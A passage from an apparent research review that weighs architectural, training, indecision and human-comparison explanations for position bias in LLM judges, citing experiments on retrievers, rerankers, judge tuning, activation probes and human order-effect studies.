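In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models from random parameters on tasks from the psychology of memory. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The models saw only lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns, so they could not pick up habits from human writing. There were three training conditions:

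- **Free recall.** The model had to output the whole list, in any order.
- **Running span.** A cue at the end of the list told the model to output the last *n* items, with *n* between 1 and 7.
- **Combined.** The model had to do both for the same list.

Free recall makes every position equally important, while running span makes the later ones more important. If every *n* is equally likely, the model needs the last item on every trial but the seventh from last on only one trial in seven.

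Models trained on running span showed recency. Models trained on free recall recalled nearly every item, so primacy showed in the order of their output rather than in their accuracy. They tended to start with the first item and work forwards, as people often do. In the combined condition, the accuracy of both GPT-2 models became U-shaped. Llama still recalled almost everything, but it began from either end of the list.

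The recency follows from what the task rewarded, but the primacy does not. In the combined condition, the model needs each of the first 57 items once per list and the last item twice, with a gradual rise in between. Nothing in the task favours the start, yet the GPT-2 models recalled the start better than the middle. The small attention-only networks of Wu and colleagues needed training data that favoured both ends to produce a U-shape, whereas the GPT-2 models produced one from data that favoured only the end.

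Salvatore and colleagues got similar results on a task closer to next-word prediction. The model was given a list of symbols, then a short run from that list followed by blanks, and had to fill in the symbols that came next. Accuracy was close to its ceiling when the runs came evenly from the whole list or mostly from the end. Training on both together produced a U-shaped accuracy curve, which was pronounced in GPT-2 and slight in Llama.

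The effect was weaker in the larger model, which matters because judges are usually larger still and have only two answers to compare. A capable judge may retrieve both answers easily. Any serial-position effect would then have to appear in which answer the judge draws on first or weighs more heavily, as it did in the order of Llama's recall.

### How the direction of reading contributes

To test whether architecture contributes to primacy, Salvatore and colleagues also trained a recurrent network and T5 on free recall. The recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and updates a running summary with each item, recalled the start of the list almost perfectly and usually began its output there. T5, whose encoder lets every item attend to the items on both sides of it, had flat accuracy across the list and was about equally likely to begin its output at any point in the list.

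GPT-2 and T5 had the same task, so the task alone cannot explain the primacy effect. T5 also writes its output one token at a time, which suggests that the effect depends on how a model reads the list. This supports a joint account, in which training determines what the model needs to retrieve and one-directional reading makes the start of the list easier to retrieve or a better place to begin. But T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its encoder, so a cleaner test would train the same network with and without a causal mask.

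To find the part of the transformer that supports primacy, the team also disrupted whole attention layers that contained strong attention sinks. Free recall got worse, most of all for the first item, but running span did not change significantly. In the combined condition, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape. Primacy and recency therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms. However, the intervention was crude, and in the GPT-2 models it damaged recall across the whole list.

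### Primacy and recency without attention

State-space models process text without any attention. They keep a memory of fixed size and update it at each token:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the new input, *h*ₜ is the memory after reading it, and *A*ₜ controls how much of the old memory remains. If *A* is 0.9 at every step, 12% of an item's original contribution remains after 20 more tokens. If *A* is 0.999, 98% remains. Since *A* is normally below 1, these models should show recency and no primacy.

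Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, found the reverse. The models received lists of 64, 128 or 256 random numbers, then classified each of a series of test numbers as in the list or not. A state-space model called S4 was most accurate on the first numbers in the list. It showed no recency effect, and the last numbers were hardest to recognise immediately after the list ended. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, was equally accurate at all positions. A transformer solved the task perfectly, so it had no errors to compare across positions.

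The LSTM result complicates the joint account. The LSTM also reads in one direction, and its task did not favour early items, but it showed no primacy, so those two conditions are not always enough to produce it. The recurrent network that did show primacy had to output the whole list, and this difference in task may explain the different result. Morita attributes S4's primacy to the model itself, because the synthetic task contained no human bias to learn.

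*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) studied state-space models already trained on ordinary text. The researchers gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of up to 128 short facts, such as "Mike likes Sara", and asked it to complete one of them. Accuracy was U-shaped, with the best recall for facts near the start and end of the list. The recency effect fits the equation above, because recent facts have had less time to decay. Random words between the list and the question reduced accuracy, especially for the most recent facts.

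For primacy, the researchers selected channels, which are separate parts of the model's memory, in which more than 70% of the stored values kept at least 70% of their strength from the start of the list to the end. When they set *A* to zero in those channels while the model read the first fact, recall of that fact fell sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels had little effect.

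Primacy and recency therefore don't require attention, or anything that works only through attention, such as RoPE or an attention sink. Attention could still cause both effects in transformers, which could produce a similar curve through a different mechanism from Mamba's. These results also don't favour training over architecture. Mamba's recency follows from its update rule, and its long-lasting channels could reflect its design, its training text or both.

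### Recency in two versions of Pythia

A better way to separate training from architecture is to keep the architecture fixed and change the training. Janik (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*. Janik gave models a list of 20 facts about named people, then unrelated text, then a question about one of the facts. The models included Pythia, a family of open transformers of various sizes, which its developers had released in two versions. In the earlier version, the training procedure varied with model size.

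All the models in the updated version showed primacy, but only some showed recency. Recency was much more consistent in the earlier version. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, lacked recency in both versions even though it has the same type of positional encoding as the others, so Janik concluded that models learn recency. A result from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, also supports this conclusion. It recalled facts better when about ten repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" separated the list from the question than when there were fewer, and a simple preference for nearby text would not produce this.

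The comparison between versions is more persuasive than the comparison between sizes, because the smallest Pythia model also has fewer layers than the largest ones, and the architectural theories predict that depth matters. But the comparison between versions shows only that recency depends on how the models are trained, not that they learned it from where useful information tends to appear in text.

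### Tuning data in search models

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, directly controlled where answers appeared in the training documents for search systems. A dense retriever turns a query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how closely their numbers match the query's. The researchers tuned eight models as retrievers in four ways, with the passage that answered the query always at the beginning of its document, always in the middle, always at the end, or equally often in each position. All four training sets had about 41,000 examples and the same mix of document lengths.

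In all eight models, the direction of the bias followed the training data. On early passages, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 (out of 1) after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on endings. On late passages, it scored 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. Balanced data greatly reduced the differences between positions. GPT-2-medium's score at its worst position was 59% below its best after training on beginnings, but only 8% below after balanced training.

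These models included encoders without a causal mask and decoders with one, and they used several types of positional encoding. Before tuning, the encoders had a mild bias towards early text and the decoders had a mild bias towards late text. Tuning largely overrode these biases, though traces remained in some models. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models learned position as a shortcut, because attending to the start is an easy way to find relevant passages when they are always near the start.

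Listwise rerankers are more like judges, because they read several passages in one prompt and rank them by relevance. Their training lists usually come from a search engine, which has already placed the most relevant passages near the top. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved a relevant passage through all 20 positions in a list. Existing rerankers did worse when the passage appeared later, including one trained partly on randomly shuffled lists.

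The researchers then tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on lists that rotated passages through different positions, and reweighted the training loss to offset the bias they had measured. The model performed almost equally well wherever the relevant passage appeared among the 20 positions, although it did worse than some rivals when that passage was among the first few. Shuffling may have failed in the earlier reranker because some bias came from architecture or pretraining, or because the shuffled lists diluted the original imbalance without removing it.

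### Judges before and after tuning

A judge could learn a slot preference in the same way. Suppose the better answer comes first in 70% of its training pairs. A judge that always chose the first slot would be right 70% of the time, and even an ideal judge would take the imbalance into account. It would estimate from the content the odds that the first answer is better, then multiply them by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. If the content alone gave the first answer a 40% chance of being better, this would raise the chance to 61%. If the two answers were swapped, the first slot's chance would rise from 60% to 78%, so the judge would choose the first slot in both orders. With balanced data the multiplier is 1, and any preference for a slot reduces accuracy.

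Developers therefore often balance the order of answers in the training data. *JudgeLM* (2023), an early example, added a swapped copy of each pair to its tuning data. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a judge trained with randomised order whose scores stayed stable when the answers were swapped. RRM-7B, another trained judge in the same comparison, scored 75.8 on one benchmark with the answers in one order and 29.6 with them in the other. The two judges differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the randomised order contributed.

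A judge tuned on balanced data can still have a position bias. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, tuned Qwen3-32B-Base to compare pieces of writing, using examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored the first answer higher about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs on which Claude had chosen the better answer in both orders, and used each pair in both orders. The tuned judge still favoured the second answer. It could not have learned this from the better answer appearing more often in that position, and Claude's own bias was towards the first answer. The preference might have come from the base model, whose position bias the paper does not report, or been a side effect of tuning.

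Jia and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on balanced pairs, with a reward for choosing the better answer. The share of verdicts for the first slot gradually approached 50%. It still fluctuated from batch to batch, and they reduced the fluctuations by giving more weight to correct verdicts for whichever slot the judge was choosing less often. If 60 of 100 verdicts went to the first slot, a correct verdict for the first slot counted 0.8 times as much as usual, and a correct verdict for the second slot counted 1.2 times as much.

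Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) report results in *J1* that allow a direct comparison of a judge before and after tuning. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about pairs of answers before giving a verdict. The table shows the model's accuracy on 350 JudgeBench pairs with the answers in each order, before training and after each of three versions of the training.

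| Judge | Accuracy, order (*a*, *b*) | Accuracy, order (*b*, *a*) | Gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 67.4% | 42.3% | +25.1 | 37.4% |
| Trained on each pair in one random order | 48.3% | 59.4% | −11.1 | 32.9% |
| Trained on each pair in both orders | 63.1% | 51.4% | +11.7 | 27.7% |
| Trained with a reward for being right in both orders | 52.3% | 64.6% | −12.3 | 26.0% |

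The large gaps on JudgeBench imply that most of the better answers share a slot in each order. If they were spread evenly over the two slots, a slot preference would help as often as it hurt, and accuracy would be about the same in both orders. This happened on another benchmark, PPE Correctness, where the untuned model scored 54.7% and 54.1% despite flipping on 44.1% of pairs. On JudgeBench, a judge does better in the order that puts most of the better answers in its preferred slot, so a change in the sign of the gap points to a change in the preferred slot. The accuracies are not enough to determine which slot that is.

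On this reading, the preferred slot changed when the model trained on each pair in one random order, and it also differed among the three trained judges. These judges shared an architecture and a starting model, and none had training data that systematically favoured a slot. The differences are hard to explain if architecture fixes the direction of the bias, or if judges simply copy an imbalance in their tuning data. Small differences in training may be enough to change which slot a judge prefers, but one reported result for each version is not enough to show how much the direction would vary between repeated runs.

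No published experiment appears to have tuned copies of one judge on pairs chosen to favour different slots, as Yu and colleagues did with retrievers. Nor does any appear to have tracked a judge's slot preference from the base model through instruction tuning and preference training. Liu and colleagues compared MPT-30B before and after instruction tuning, but they did not test it as a judge. Preference training could introduce a slot preference if the reward model, which scores answers during that training, is biased. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models and warned that models trained with them could learn it.

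The missing experiment is feasible because the developers of OLMo 3, an open family of models, released checkpoints from each stage of training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used them to trace a different bias, toward harmless options. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, this bias changed little during instruction tuning and rose sharply at preference training. In a sister model whose preference data compared the quality of reasoning, it stayed near the base model's level throughout. The same method would show when a slot preference appears and whether it depends on the type of preference data.

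### Can training override the starting tendency?

Defenders of the architectural explanation can reply that training cannot be the origin of the U-shaped influence profile, because Chowdhury showed that it exists before training begins. Behavior that matches this initial profile may also be easier to learn. Salvatore and colleagues' combined task fits this view, since primacy appeared even though the task did not reward it.

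But architecture gives a judge at most an initial bias, which later training can strengthen, cancel or reverse. The retrievers reversed theirs after about 41,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with all the data a judge is trained on. The judges in *J1* apparently changed which position they favored without any change in architecture.

The training explanation also has a weakness, because it can fit almost any result. If a judge favours the first slot, one can suppose that its training data favoured that slot too, and developers rarely publish enough of it for anyone to check. The explanation makes a definite prediction only when experimenters control the data.

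Suppose researchers tuned one copy of a judge on pairs with the better answer first 80% of the time, and another on pairs with it second 80% of the time, then tested both on balanced pairs. If one copy chose the first answer 70% of the time and the other 30%, the tuning data would explain the whole preference. If they chose it 80% and 40% of the time, the average would be 60%, and the ten points above 50% would have to come from something the copies share, such as their architecture or pretraining.

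## The case that position decides when the judge is undecided

The architectural and training explanations both treat position as a constant influence on the verdict. A rival view, which gives position a smaller role, holds that the judge processes both answers adequately and, when it clearly prefers one, chooses it in either order. When it has no clear preference but must still name a winner, it defaults to the answer in a particular position. A verdict that flips when the answers are swapped would then be a sign of indecision, not of the judge neglecting one of the answers.

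### Always answering "A"

The idea comes from research on what models prefer in general. When GPT-4o is asked whether it would rather receive $3,000 or a car, it answers "A" whichever option that is. It chooses $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. The model therefore has consistent preferences, and order matters only when the options are close in value. The prompt accepts only "A" or "B", so always answering "A" may be how the model expresses indifference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a similar habit but favours "B".

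One way to test this is to fit a statistical model to a language model's choices. It gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a spread *σ*(*x*), and predicts how often the language model will choose *x* over *y*:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))]

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference in utility into a probability, so equal utilities give 50–50. If the language model always answers "A" on some pair, asking in only one order makes it look as if the model firmly prefers whichever outcome came first. Averaging over both orders gives 50–50 instead. If the constant "A" expresses indifference, utilities fitted to the averaged choices should better predict choices on pairs left out of the fit. They did, by a clear margin, across a wide range of models. Order effects also became rarer as models grew larger and their preferences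 firmer.

These results fit the indifference hypothesis, but they would also fit a model that slightly prefers the car and has a slot preference strong enough to override that. Such a model would also answer "A" in both orders, and averaging would again improve the fit, this time by cancelling the slot preference. The test shows that such answers carry little information about the outcomes, but not that the model has no preference between them.

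Averaging can also make a judge look more indifferent than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, calculated the size of this effect for judges that compare answers. Let *D* be the rate at which a judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. When two answers are close in quality, the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality in the averaged verdicts is its true sensitivity multiplied by 1 − *D*². A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has *D* = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it appears to have only 36% of its true sensitivity. The formula closely matched the loss of sensitivity they measured in 15 real judges.

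A judge may also average 50–50 on a pair because it draws on conflicting rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The models often chose in cycles, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. A single ranking with random noise could not explain cycles this strong, even when the prompt wording and presentation order were fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. A model that draws equally on two opposed rankings would split evenly on a pair without being indifferent to it.

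### When the judge can declare a tie

If a judge picks by position because it can't declare a tie, allowing ties should remove that effect. Models do use neutral options when they have them. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer that they had no preference or that it depended, and when asked to state their preferences, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued lives in all countries equally when a neutral answer was available, but ranked the countries when it wasn't. Forcing a choice can therefore make a model appear to have a preference, but neither result is about the order of the options.

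Judges that can declare a tie still show slot preferences. *The Format is the Filter* used a five-grade scale that includes a tie, and about 4,000 of its comparisons paired an answer with an exact copy of itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash declared a tie on 95.8% of these and Qwen3.5-9B on 99.6%. A Nemotron model did so on only 42.3%, and strongly favoured the first slot in the rest. Each judge also made 500 comparisons in both orders. On the scale from −2 to +2, the slot preference averaged 0.33 towards the second slot for DeepSeek and Qwen, and 0.89 towards the first for Nemotron. Since DeepSeek and Qwen almost always graded identical answers as ties, their slot preference must have come from pairs that differed.

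The indifference hypothesis can survive this if judges fail to recognise a tie when two equally good answers are worded differently. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. For ten artificial tasks with five requirements each, they built 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, and other pairs in which one answer met every requirement the other met, plus up to five more. Three judges compared the answers in both orders and could declare a tie. The first three columns of results count the 60 equal pairs, and the last two give the share of verdicts for the better answer on unequal pairs.

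| Judge | Same slot in both orders | Same answer in both orders | Tie in at least one order | Better answer chosen, gap of 1 | Better answer chosen, gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58 | 2 | 0 | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 | 27 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5 | 0 | 55 | 94% | 100% |

The Llama model behaved almost exactly as the rival view predicts. Position decided nearly every equal pair and none of the pairs with the largest gap. With a gap of one requirement, it scored 61%, not far above the 50% that a judge would score by always choosing the same slot. It declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank texts, so it could use the tie option, but it did not use it for equally good answers in different words.

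A judge need not choose by position when two answers don't differ in the requirements they meet. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same answer in both orders on 27 of these equal pairs, presumably because of some feature outside the checklist. The tasks were few and simple, and a gap of five requirements is far larger than most differences between modern chatbots' answers.

### Verdicts taken before the judge is ready

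Some evaluation tools take a judge's verdict without letting it write anything. They compare the probabilities of the two verdict tokens, such as "A" and "B", as the first token of the reply, even if the judge would have started with another word. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared this forced reading with the verdict the same judge reached when it could write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 on a second attempt.

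They tested five small judges: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The answer pairs came from JudgeBench and LLMBar, a set of comparisons about following instructions. They prompted each judge to answer with a single character, and counted it as ready on a pair if its most probable first token was a verdict with the answers in either order. On JudgeBench, the Qwen3 judges were not ready on 12% to 49% of pairs, usually because they would have begun by reasoning.

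On the 924 pairs where a judge was not ready, the forced verdict flipped on 829 (89.7%) and the generated verdict on 439 (47.5%). Since there were no ties, a flip means that the judge chose the same slot twice. In 827 of the 829 forced flips, that slot was the first. The judges seem to have defaulted to the first slot before they had worked out an answer.

Letting the judge write removed much of this default but did not make the verdicts reliable. The generated verdicts still flipped on 47.5% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy on these pairs was also near chance for both forced and generated verdicts. For the forced verdicts, this follows almost automatically from the flipping, because a judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other. The result for the generated verdicts is more informative, because over half of them did not flip and could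 have been mostly right. The judges apparently did not know the answers, as the rival view requires.

All 924 pairs come from Qwen3 judges on JudgeBench, and three of the five conditions used the same 8-billion-parameter model with different labels. Llama and Phi were ready to answer so often that they left only 19 pairs to compare. Both judges are also a problem for the rival view. On JudgeBench, Llama led with a verdict on 99.8% of pairs but still flipped on 58.2%, and Phi led with one on 97.1% but flipped on about 54%. A judge can evidently be ready to answer without having a firm preference, and it can commit to a slot immediately.

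The experiment doesn't fully separate slots from labels either. Qwen3-8B favoured the first slot whether the labels were X and Y, A and B, or 1 and 2, which rules out a preference for one particular letter. But Villuri and colleagues report no condition in which the first answer carried the later label, such as Y before X. The default could therefore be a preference for whichever label normally comes first in its sequence.

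### Signs of a flip inside the judge

If indecision causes flips, it should be detectable before the answers are swapped. Shaik and colleagues tried to detect it in four judges. Each judge wrote a short explanation, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and then a verdict. Just before the verdict, the researchers recorded the judge's activations, the numbers that make up its internal representation. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from those activations whether the verdict would flip. The probe had no access to the swapped prompt.

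They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that flips gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the probe with two simpler predictors on 534 JudgeBench pairs. The first is the gap between the scores of the two verdict tokens. The second adds the judge's stated confidence, the judge's first choice and the difference in length between the answers.

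| Judge | Flip rate | AUROC, verdict gap | AUROC, all simple signals | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.657 | 0.668 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.518 | 0.508 | 0.621 |

The probe beat the simple signals for every judge. It also worked on MT-Bench without retraining, with scores from 0.685 to 0.853. Something in the judge's state before the verdict is therefore related to whether order will matter. For Qwen3-8B, a narrow gap between the verdict tokens also predicted flips fairly well, which is consistent with indecision. For Llama, the gap barely predicted them. Llama's explanation may have already made its verdict confident, or many of its flips may have had little to do with indecision. Flip rates also don't fall steadily with model size, since Qwen3-8B flipped more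 often than Qwen3-4B.

Shaik and colleagues caution that a probe can find information that the judge itself does not use. The activations might reflect the question's difficulty or subject, which could correlate with flips without causing them. Repeating the prompt in the same order changed no verdicts, so any indecision did not show up as randomness.

Accuracy is only indirect evidence that the judges were undecided. In the original order, they were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs where the verdict flipped and on 60% to 69% of the others. But a flipped verdict is right in exactly one of the two orders, so accuracy on those pairs had to be near 50% unless the right verdicts were unevenly divided between the orders. A judge with firm but order-dependent opinions would produce the same figure. The higher accuracy on the other pairs does show that consistent verdicts contained some real information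 about quality.

A better test is whether the judge represents the right answer internally even when its verdict is wrong. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes on 50 judges to predict which answer people had labelled as better. On adversarial LLMBar pairs, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders, were right 45.6% of the time. The probes were right 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. On JudgeBench, however, the probes reached only 54.8%, against 54.5% for the averaged verdicts.

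This supports the rival view for JudgeBench, which supplied the pairs for both of the flip studies above. These judges seem to have had little usable information about which answer was better, so a slot preference had little to override. This also limits how far the flip studies generalise, because on other benchmarks a judge can give a wrong verdict while still having recoverable information about the better answer. A wrong verdict there is not good evidence that the judge was undecided.

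A judge whose verdict flips with the order can still have a weak preference. For example, it might give answer *a* a 90% chance of winning when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The verdict flips, but the average is 65% in favour of *a*. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of combining the orders. They either took a verdict from each order and combined the verdicts, or averaged the probabilities and then took one verdict. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a collection of labelled answer pairs, and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench.

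The method makes no difference when the two orders give the same verdict, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the verdicts differed. In many of these pairs, the judge favoured the better answer, but too weakly to outweigh the effect of position. "Undecided" therefore has to include weak preferences as well as none. This brings the rival view closer to the idea that the judge always prefers one slot, but that this preference shows only when it rates the two answers nearly equal.

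Reasoning before the verdict has mixed effects on this weak preference. It reduced flips when Qwen3 judges were not ready to answer, but Wang, Zhang and Choi found that it made severe position bias more common. They also found that explanations narrow the spread of a judge's verdict probabilities as the judge commits to one line of reasoning. If that reasoning starts with a slight lean towards one slot, the explanation could turn the lean into a confident verdict.

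### Why one slot and not the other

Indecision can explain when a verdict flips, but not which slot the judge favors. A judge that rates two answers equally could pick either slot, or alternate. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet default to opposite slots, as do the DeepSeek and Nemotron judges. The strength of the default also varies. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gave two OpenAI judges 29 questions with closely matched answers, 50 times each. The first slot won most often on 72% of the questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, though with so few questions the 59% can't be distinguished from chance.

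Uncertainty alone doesn't explain which position a judge favours, but a serial-position effect might. If the judge's computation gives the first answer slightly more influence, and influence counts in an answer's favour, that small advantage could decide a comparison when the judge rates the contents almost equally. Uncertainty would then explain when position matters, and the serial-position effect would explain which position is favoured, so both accounts can be right. However, a slot preference learned in training or a preference for a label could also determine which answer is favoured.

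The OSCAR model gives this combination a simple form. For answers with quality scores *s*₁ and *s*₂ in the first and second slots, the probability that the first slot wins is:

P(first) = *σ*(*γ*(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + *β*)

Here *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The sensitivity *γ* measures how strongly the judge responds to quality, and *β* is its slot preference, positive when it favors the first slot. The full model also has terms for length and for answers from the judge's own model family. If the judge picks the more probable winner, swapping the two answers flips its verdict when the quality term is smaller in size than *β*.

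A judge with *β* = 1 picks the first of two equally good answers 73% of the time. If one answer is better and the quality term is 0.5, the better answer wins 82% of the time when it is first and only 38% when it is second, so the order changes which answer is more likely to win. If the quality term is 3, the better answer wins 98% of the time when first and 88% when second. Position still affects its chances, but it is more likely to win in either order.

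Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 65,208 judgments in four datasets. Giving each judge its own slot term reduced prediction error on held-out questions by 14% to 23%, far more than adjusting for length or model family did. This is good evidence that slot preferences are stable traits of particular judges under the conditions of those datasets, but it does not show where the preferences come from. Some preferences are also too strong for "default" to be a useful description. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first slot in more than 99% of verdicts on pairs it judged in both orders, so it was either undecided about nearly everything or unable to act on its preferences between answers.

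Pairs with a large difference in quality could help to separate the explanations, because they predict different things there:

- **A pure default.** Position should have no effect once the judge has a clear preference. With a quality term of 3, the better answer should win about 95% of the time in either slot.
- **A constant slot preference.** The verdict should stop flipping, but its probability should still move with the order, as in the 98% and 88% above.
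- **Poor use of one slot.** Flips could persist however large the difference. If the worse answer contains a decisive mistake, the judge might notice it in one slot and miss it in the other.

Flip rates alone cannot distinguish a pure default from a constant slot preference, since neither would cause flips on clear pairs. Telling them apart would require the verdict probabilities in both orders, sorted by the size of the quality difference, and none of the studies described here reports them in that form. Pairs of poor answers would be another check, because a fixed default should still favour the same slot, while a bias that comes from one slot's greater influence should reverse.

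In the first reports, from 2023, judges already seemed to differ on clear pairs. GPT-4 almost stopped flipping when one model was much weaker, as expected from either a default or a constant slot preference. ChatGPT still flipped on more than half of the same pairs. It may have been unable to tell good answers from poor ones, or its slot preference may have outweighed a difference it detected.

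## The comparison with human raters

The remaining explanation of position bias is that AI judges resemble human raters. Testing it requires separating two effects of order on people that are easy to confuse. Order affects memory, so people recall some items in a list better than others. It also affects judgment, so people rate or choose an item differently depending on when they see it, even if they have forgotten nothing.

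### Memory for lists

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus named the serial-position effect in the nineteenth century, after experiments on himself. The best-known measurements are Bennet Murdock's from 1962. According to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, Murdock gave 103 psychology students lists of 10 to 40 words, at one word every one or two seconds. The students had a minute and a half to recall the words in any order. Another summary, *Serial Position Effect*, reports that in all six conditions they recalled the last words best and the first words next best. Recall was flat for the words in between, most clearly in the 40-word lists.

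The usual explanation is that primacy and recency have different causes. People repeat words to themselves as a list goes on, and they repeat the first words most because there are few others to repeat early on. The last words are still in short-term memory when the test begins. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, Rundus and Atkinson (1969) showed eight Stanford students lists of 20 nouns, one card every five seconds, and had them repeat aloud any words they liked from the list so far. On average, the students repeated the first word during 6.5 of the cards, the tenth during 3.0 and the last only during its own. The more often they had repeated a word, the more likely they were to recall it. They also recalled 92% of the words they had repeated during the last card, and they were no more likely to recall the final word than the others in that group.

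Earlier experiments had shown that doing arithmetic between the list and the test removed the recency effect but not the primacy effect. The details of the theory are less well established. *A&S model does not fit Murdock data* argues that the theory's standard mathematical version makes several wrong predictions, such as that people should recall the most words when they start with the last one.

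This theory explains little about a list of two. A person comparing two long answers may forget details of the first, but won't forget that it existed. People also tend to begin recall at the start of very short lists, and they begin near the end more often as lists get longer.

### Order effects in comparisons

Research on judgment is closer to what an AI judge does. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, described what he called the time-order error. When people compare two equal stimuli one after the other, such as two weights, they tend to judge one of them as greater. Hellström, in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, explains this by supposing that people blend each stimulus with a reference level, roughly what they would expect from the background, and that the blend differs between the first stimulus and the second:

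*d* = *k*{[*s*₁*ψ*₁ + (1 − *s*₁)*ψ*ᵣ] − [*s*₂*ψ*₂ + (1 − *s*₂)*ψ*ᵣ]}

Here *ψ*₁ and *ψ*₂ are the strengths of the two impressions, *ψ*ᵣ is the reference level, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the weights on the stimuli, and *k* sets the scale. A positive *d* favours the first stimulus. If both impressions have the same strength *ψ*, this reduces to:

*d* = *k*(*s*₁ − *s*₂)(*ψ* − *ψ*ᵣ)

Suppose *k* is 1, the reference level is 0, and the weights are 0.8 for the first stimulus and 1.0 for the second. Two pleasant tunes, each with a strength of +10, give *d* = −2, so the listener prefers the second. Two unpleasant tunes, each with a strength of −10, give *d* = +2, so the listener prefers the first. The toy judge in the discussion of architecture reversed its preference in the same way.

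There is some evidence for this reversal in people. Hellström recounts that Koh found in 1967 that listeners preferred the second of two equally pleasant musical excerpts and the first of two equally unpleasant ones. In Hellström's own experiments, 32 people compared colour patterns and 30 people compared short jingles, with 80 pairs each. In both, the second item had significantly more weight. The average shift towards the second item was not significant in either, so the results support unequal weights better than a general preference for the second item.

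Hellström applies the same idea to the wording of questions. In a study by Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann, 35% of students found tennis more exciting than soccer when the question named tennis first, and 77% did when it named soccer first. When the students compared their male and female teachers for empathy, the group named first had the advantage instead. Hellström suggests that students thought well of sports and less well of teachers, which would explain why the effect reversed. But nobody measured those attitudes, and Wänke suggested instead that people asked to compare X with Y look mainly for the features of X.

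*Time- and Space-Order Effects in Timed Discrimination of Brightness and Size* also reports that order effects for paired stimuli changed in both size and direction with the magnitude and separation of the stimuli.

### Quick choices

Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, argue for a more general preference for the first item, which appears when people choose without thinking. At a Boston train station, an experimenter put two similar pieces of bubble gum on a clipboard, one just after the other, and let each of 207 adults keep one. Among those told to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% of those told to think before choosing.

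This resembles the behaviour of the Qwen3 judges that defaulted to the first slot when they had to answer early. But the evidence that thinking removes the effect in people is weak. The quick group had 113 people, which leaves about 94 in the other, so a difference of 11 percentage points is only about 1.6 standard errors.

Carney and Banaji also tested whether going first merely strengthens an impression, good or bad. They showed 31 people photographs of two convicted criminals and measured how quickly they associated each with being better or worse for parole. This measure favored the first criminal. Under Hellström's model, if the two items have unequal weights, the preferred position should instead change when both options are bad. The effect was not significant when people stated their preferences openly. Human studies therefore support both a preference that reverses when the options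 are bad and a fixed preference for the first item, but the samples were small and the measures differed.

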